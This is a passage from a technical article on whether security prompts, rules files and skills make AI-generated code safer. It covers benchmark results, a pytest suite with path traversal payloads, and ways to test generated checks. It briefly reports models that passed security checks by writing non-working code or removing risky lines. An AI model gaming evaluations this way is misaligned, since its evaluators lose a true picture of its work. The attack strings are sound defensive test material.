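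These figures don't justify Flood's recommendation to give no security guidance to models that run locally. The detectors didn't run the code, and the study's main ranking places StarCoder2, a small open model, above both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 when those two ran without a coding application. A short or incomplete program contains fewer lines for a detector to flag, which might explain both the odd ranking and the apparent harm from asking for more security code. The study also calls one of its nine models GPT-4 in one table and GPT-4o in another.

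In *BaxBench*, where programs had to work and resist real attacks, naming the weaknesses raised the secure-and-correct rate of Qwen2.5 Coder from 12% to 18%. Flood advises against security prompts for this model family, among others, though the versions may differ in size. The gains of about 6 points for the Claude models are more convincing than the small losses elsewhere, because with 730 requests, chance alone can easily move a score by 2 points.

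### Instructions added to real ChatGPT requests

Researchers wrote most of the requests in these experiments, but *WildCode Revisited* used conversations that real people had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. In 1,214 English conversations where a static analyser had flagged the generated code, an automatic classifier found only six follow-up messages from users about secure coding.

The researchers took 1,126 requests that had led to flagged code and gave them to five newer models from OpenAI, Cohere and Alibaba. They tried each request without guidance and with each of three openings: an instruction to act as a security researcher, a warning that the code had a security issue, and a list of a static analyser's findings.

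Most models had the lowest risk score when they were given the analyser's findings, while assigning them the role of security researcher gave no consistent benefit. But the score is the average severity of the flaws detected, so it does not reflect how many there are. If a model wrote ten programs, each with one path traversal flaw rated 5, the score would be 5, and fixing nine of the flaws would not change it. Adding ten minor flaws rated 1 to the original ten would lower the score to 3, even though the code would be less secure.

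The statistical tests also support the analyser's findings less than the ranking suggests. The role prompt differed significantly from both the analyser prompt and the plain request, but those two did not differ significantly from each other. A count of flaws per program would have been more useful in practice.

Refusals also affected the comparison, because they changed which programs were left to score. Some models declined requests that ChatGPT had originally answered, and the number of refusals varied with the model and the opening.

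### Rules and skills for coding agents

Developers who use agents are more likely to put security guidance in a rules file or a skill than in each request. Flood tested one such skill with GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex application. With the skill, the number of programs that the detectors found vulnerable fell from 125 of 730 to 90, and the score rose from 78.7% to 83.8%.

Using Codex seemed to matter more than adding the skill. GPT-5.4 scored 59.5% when it answered the same requests directly, 19 points lower than in Codex without the skill. This may be because an agent can revise its work, though the study didn't investigate the cause. The study also tested each arrangement only once on the full set of requests and gave no separate result for path traversal.

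In Cisco's comparison, described earlier, agents also did better with the CodeGuard rules than without them. Neither comparison included attacks on the programs or tests of whether they still worked.

### Results by level of instruction

The results that concern file paths or input checks directly come from only a few of these experiments:

| Instruction | Path traversal | Other input checks | Effect on working code |
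|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | Large fall in reasoning models, small fall in most others | Little change | Fewer working programs in most models |
| Weakness named | 8% or less in 8 of 11 models | Log injection fell sharply, missing limits barely | Further losses in most models |
| Checklist | No overall figure | CWE-20 findings fell by less than half | Not tested |
| Self-written prompt | Poor for GPT-4.1 | CWE-20 findings fell by less than half | Not tested |
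| Exact check stated | 1,600 of 1,756 vulnerable servers repaired | Not tested | Automatic tests after each attempt |

The first two rows are from *BaxBench* and the next two are from Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues. The last row, for the two-dot rule that Akhoundali and colleagues gave GPT-4, isn't directly comparable with the others because GPT-4 was repairing existing servers over repeated attempts.

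None of these experiments gave the same models the same file-handling tasks with all three levels of instruction. The benefit of specifying the check, in addition to naming the weakness, probably depends on the model. For o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, naming path traversal reduced the measured vulnerability rate to zero, so specifying the check could improve little except resistance to attacks that the testers hadn't tried. Llama had much more room to improve because 25% of its programs were still vulnerable. Specifying the check should help most with limits that no model can infer, such as the maximum size of an unpacked archive.

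## Testing whether the generated check works

Someone has to run a particular program and attack it to find out whether it is safe, because an average from an experiment can't show that. For a download endpoint, this takes a few minutes. The tests below are for the endpoint in the check-specific instruction, `GET /download?name=...`, which reads its base directory from `app.config["FILES_DIR"]`.

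### A marker file outside the base directory

The tests put a marker file of random characters outside the base directory, as Akhoundali and colleagues did, and try to download it. A status code is weaker evidence than the marker's contents, because some servers send an error page with a success code.

```python
import secrets
import pytest
from app import app

@pytest.fixture
def site(tmp_path):
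    base, sibling = tmp_path / "files", tmp_path / "files-private"
    (base / "2025").mkdir(parents=True)
    sibling.mkdir()
    (base / "report.pdf").write_bytes(b"first")
    (base / "2025" / "minutes..final.pdf").write_bytes(b"second")
    marker = secrets.token_hex(16)
    for folder in (tmp_path, sibling):
        (folder / "flag.pdf").write_text(marker)
    (base / "link.pdf").symlink_to(tmp_path / "flag.pdf")
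    app.config["FILES_DIR"] = str(base)
    return app.test_client(), tmp_path, marker.encode()

@pytest.mark.parametrize("name", [
    "../flag.pdf", "2025/../../flag.pdf", "....//flag.pdf",
    "ROOT/flag.pdf", "%2e%2e%2fflag.pdf",
    "../files-private/flag.pdf", "link.pdf", "..\\flag.pdf"])
def test_attack(site, name):
    client, root, marker = site
    name = name.replace("ROOT", str(root))
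    reply = client.get("/download", query_string={"name": name})
    assert marker not in reply.data      # is it secure?
    assert reply.status_code == 404      # does it refuse as instructed?

@pytest.mark.parametrize("name, content", [
    ("report.pdf", b"first"), ("2025/minutes..final.pdf", b"second")])
def test_ordinary(site, name, content):
    client, _, _ = site
    reply = client.get("/download", query_string={"name": name})
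    assert reply.status_code == 200 and reply.data == content
```

The marker is called `flag.pdf` because some generated programs check only the extension. Such a program would refuse `flag.txt` every time and appear safe.

| Value of `name` | Fault it reveals |
|---|---|
| `../flag.pdf` | No containment check |
| `2025/../../flag.pdf` | A check that looks only at the start of the name |
| `....//flag.pdf` | Deleting `../` once and using what is left |
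| The marker's absolute path | A filter for dots, followed by a join that discards the base |
| `%2e%2e%2fflag.pdf` | Decoding the name again after the check |
| `../files-private/flag.pdf` | Comparing paths as strings, so a sibling directory with the same prefix passes |
| `link.pdf` | Checking the text of the path without following symbolic links |
| `..\flag.pdf` | Treating only `/` as a separator (on Windows) |

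The test client encodes each value, so it sends the fifth one as `%252e%252e%252f`, which Flask decodes back to the value in the table. Passing the backslash test on Linux doesn't show that the check works, because Linux treats a backslash as an ordinary character in a file name. If the program will run on Windows, the tests have to run there too.

The second row is there because the request that succeeded against two of the servers Akhoundali and colleagues exploited began with a folder name, `images/`. The sibling directory row is there because the example code in a widely used guide can fail that test. PortSwigger's *Path traversal*, from a company that makes security testing software, recommends a containment check and illustrates it in Java with `startsWith(BASE_DIRECTORY)`, which fails the sibling test unless the base directory ends with a slash.

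Tests can also be faulty, and running the whole set on a program with a known flaw helps reveal this. On Linux, a program that only combines base and name with `os.path.join` should return the marker for five of the eight attacks: the first two, the absolute path, the sibling directory and the link. If it never returns the marker, the tests are broken. The repaired endpoint should pass every test. `send_from_directory` will fail the link test, which is acceptable if only trusted people can add files to the directory.

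### Requests that the client cleans up

The endpoint above takes the name from the query string, the part of a URL after the question mark, and clients send that part without resolving any dots. Many file servers take the name from the URL's path instead, as in `/files/report.pdf`. Here a test by hand can go wrong without any sign of trouble:

1. The tester enters `http://localhost:5000/files/../flag.pdf` in a browser.
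2. The browser resolves the `..` itself and requests `/flag.pdf`.
3. The server has no page at that address and returns a 404.
4. The tester concludes that the server blocked the attack, which never reached it.

Clients do this because the standard for URLs tells them to remove such segments. curl does so as well. In *curl ootw*, a blog post on curl's options, the address `/hello/../to/../your/../file` reaches the server as `/file`. Security researchers objected as soon as curl introduced this behaviour, and version 7.42.0 added an option that turns it off:

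```bash
curl --path-as-is "http://localhost:5000/files/../flag.pdf"
```

Akhoundali and colleagues believe this trap is the main reason developers kept defending the Node.js file server for more than 15 years. Posting a working attack in any of those discussions could have settled the argument.

Encoding the dots doesn't reliably stop a client from removing them before it sends the request. The WHATWG URL standard requires browsers to treat `%2e%2e` as two dots and a backslash as a slash. Gu (2021) found that curl removed `..` but left `%2e%2e` alone, though newer versions may differ. Test scripts built on curl's library can have the same problem, because the library also cleans up paths by default, according to curl's manual. The server's log shows which path arrived.

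Software in front of the application can hide a flaw in the same way. According to PortSwigger, web servers may strip traversal sequences from the URL path before passing it to the application. GitLab's *Path traversal* notes that most popular servers block the plain `../` but other encodings may get past them. A tester should therefore attack the application directly, because another installation may have a different server in front of it.

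### Tests for an upload

With an upload, the response doesn't show where the file went, so the tester has to compare the disk before and after each request. The PDF upload instruction already lists the basic tests, including a traversal name and several files to refuse. A few more are worth adding:

- Repeat the traversal name with `%2e%2e%2f` in place of each `../`, since some servers strip the plain form from upload names.
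- Upload two different files with the same name and check that both survive.
- Send a PDF of 5,242,879 bytes, one byte below the limit, which the program should accept. Send a much larger file in chunks, with no declared size.
- After every refusal, check that no file or database record remains.

A program that unpacks archives also needs a test with a tar file that contains a symbolic link to a directory outside the extraction folder, followed by a file whose path goes through that link.

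### Static analysis, exploit tests and a second model

Someone with hundreds of programs to judge may prefer to scan the code or ask another model to review it. Both methods are less reliable than running an attack, but they can find problems that the attack misses.

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) checked two static analyzers against human judgment. Reviewers read 1,080 Python programs written by GPT-4o and found the expected weakness in 39% of them. CodeQL detected 34% of the vulnerable programs, and a third of its warnings were wrong. Semgrep detected 54%, but 48% of its warnings were wrong.

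Semgrep still passed about the same share of programs as the reviewers (60% versus 61%), because its missed flaws and false alarms nearly cancelled out. A study can therefore report an accurate overall rate from a tool that is wrong about many individual programs.

Static analysis is repeatable, needs few resources, and covers parts of a program that no test reaches. But a tool can only apply the rules it has. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* warns that static analysis can reward a superficial rewrite that removes the warning but not the flaw. Tools also flag safe code as vulnerable, as with the disputed parameterised queries in the study by Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues.

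Reviews by a second model tend to flag flaws that don't exist. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2026) inspected 44 generated programs by hand. Three static analysers each missed flaws in 12 to 19 of them. Two models missed fewer flaws but had a false positive rate of nearly 50%. One of the models flagged a program for leaking sensitive data through its logs, although the program had no logging.

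Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, combined all three methods. They scanned 1,355 Python files with two analysers, which found nothing in 654. GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, then suspected 394 flaws in those clean files and tried to exploit each one in an isolated container. It confirmed 120 flaws in 83 files, so at least one in eight of the "clean" files was exploitable. (The files came from collections of risky code, so the share would be lower in ordinary software.)

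Only 7 of the 35 suspected path traversals and none of the suspected input validation flaws were confirmed. Some of the others were surely false alarms. In other cases the model may have failed to find an attack that works. The same model raised the suspicion and wrote the attack, so one misunderstanding could affect both steps. The scan took 77 seconds, and the other two steps took almost 29 hours.

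An exploit test also misses vulnerabilities that its attacks don't trigger. Akhoundali and colleagues put their attacks in the URL's path, so their test would have missed a vulnerable `/download?name=` endpoint. They also couldn't attack the many flagged programs that wouldn't start.

| Method | What it misses | What it wrongly reports |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Absent checks, and faulty ones that match no rule | Safe code whose protection it doesn't recognise |
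| Exploit test | Attacks and inputs nobody tried, programs that won't start | Very little, mainly access that the owner intended |
| Second model | Flaws that look like working checks | Many flaws that don't exist |

Models can also help by sorting an analyser's warnings. *ZeroFalse* (2025) reports that this removed many false alarms without losing real flaws, but sorting can't recover a flaw that the analyser never reported. For a single endpoint, a second model is probably most useful for suggesting attacks that the tester can then run. Specific questions help. Firouzi and Ghafari describe a redirect check that GPT-4o repeatedly offered as secure and that both analysers passed. It accepted `https://example.com@evil.com`, which leads to `evil.com`. GPT-4o found the problem once the researchers mentioned "open redirect risks".

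### The case for testing outcomes

Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *CWEVAL*, argue that a benchmark should judge a program by what it does when it runs, whatever its code looks like. Their example is a function that should redirect visitors only to `example.com` and its subdomains. CodeQL's rule for faulty versions of this check catches a program that tests whether `.example.com` appears anywhere in the host name. That test also accepts `a.example.com.attack.com`. But if the program first stores `example.com` in a variable and then makes much the same test, CodeQL reports nothing.

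They also show a program that they consider secure but that CodeQL correctly flags as vulnerable. It tests whether the last two parts of the host name, taken together, end in `example.com`, so it accepts `attack-example.com`, whose last two parts are `attack-example` and `com`. The mistake strengthens their argument, because their own security tests include `https://attack-example.com`, and running the program on that input would have exposed the flaw that careful readers had missed.

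Each task in the benchmark has functional tests, security tests and at least two sample solutions, including one secure and one insecure. The secure solution must pass every test, while the insecure one must pass the functional tests but fail a security test, which shows that the flaw is real and that the tests detect it. Some flaws don't show in a function's return value, so some tests measure running time or check for illegal memory access instead.

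### Comparing two prompts

The same tests can show whether an instruction helps. One program from each prompt isn't enough, because a model's answers vary. A small comparison needs four steps:

1. Write two prompts that differ only in the security instruction. Both must give the URL and the `FILES_DIR` setting, or the tests won't work on the baseline programs.
2. Generate 30 programs from each, every one in a new session, with the same model and settings. Alternate between the prompts in case the provider updates the model partway through.
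3. Run the same tests on all 60. A program is exploitable if any reply contains the marker. The 404 doesn't count here, because the baseline prompt never asked for it.
4. Keep all 30 programs in each total, including those that don't start.

Suppose that 18 of the 30 programs are exploitable without the instruction and 6 of the 30 with it. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The rate falls from 60% to 20%, or by 40 percentage points. The uncertainty depends on both rates and on the number of programs:

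√(0.6 × 0.4 / 30 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 30) ≈ 0.115

Multiplying this standard error by 1.96 gives 0.226, so the 95% interval runs from about 17 to 63 points. The instruction almost certainly helped, but the benefit could be modest or huge. With the same percentages, the interval would be 1 to 79 points for 10 programs per group and 28 to 52 points for 100.

The formula fails when no program in a group is exploitable, because it then gives that group an uncertainty of zero. It is better in that case to calculate the chance of the result directly. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of finding no exploitable program in 30 would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. If it were 5%, the chance would be 21%. Finding none in 30 is therefore compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the true rate is 3/*n* when none of *n* programs is exploitable, so lowering the limit to 1% takes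 about 300 programs.

These intervals apply to only one request. Rahman and colleagues found that a model usually makes the same omission every time it gets the same task, so testing 30 download endpoints reveals little about archive extraction. Testing three programs for each of ten tasks would cover more kinds of request, but the estimate would be less precise than one from 30 independent results. If the three programs for each task always turned out alike, each group would have only ten independent results.

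### Counting only programs that work

A program that serves nothing passes every attack test, so both groups need the functional tests. When Dai and colleagues asked a model to create some text files, using a method meant to make its code more secure, it wrote a function with no working code, which would have counted as secure. In 58 of 63 programs that another such method made secure but unusable, the model had simply removed the risky lines.

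The invented comparison might continue like this:

| Result | No instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Works, but exploitable | 18 | 6 |
| Works and is secure | 10 | 16 |
| Doesn't work | 2 | 8 |

The secure-and-correct rate rose from 33% to 53%, a gain of 20 points (95% interval about −5 to 45). The share of exploitable programs fell by twice as many points. The instruction clearly reduced the number of vulnerable programs, but it may not have increased the number that were both secure and correct.

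Peng and colleagues found such a loss that the usual separate tests had missed. SafeCoder, a training method, had appeared to make a small CodeLlama model much more secure without reducing its functionality, because its developers measured security on one set of tasks and functionality on another. On tasks that test both, the share of working programs fell from 31% to 15%, and the share that were both secure and correct fell from 14% to 7%. The model may have learned to avoid writing security-sensitive code at all.

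A one-sentence reminder to write secure code raised the secure-and-correct rate of Claude 3.5 Haiku from 43% to 47%, but lowered that of Llama 3.1 70B from 40% to 37% because fewer of Llama's programs worked.

Benchmarks often report such rates for several attempts. In CWEval, func-sec@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* programs is both functional and secure. If *c* of *n* generated programs meet both conditions, func-sec@*k* equals 1 − C(*n*−*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C counts the ways to choose *k* programs. For *k* = 1 this is *c*/*n*, which gives the 33% and 53% above. For *k* = 10, both groups score over 99%, so the difference between the prompts nearly disappears. The score for *k* = 10 is useful only to someone who tests all ten programs and can pick out a good one.
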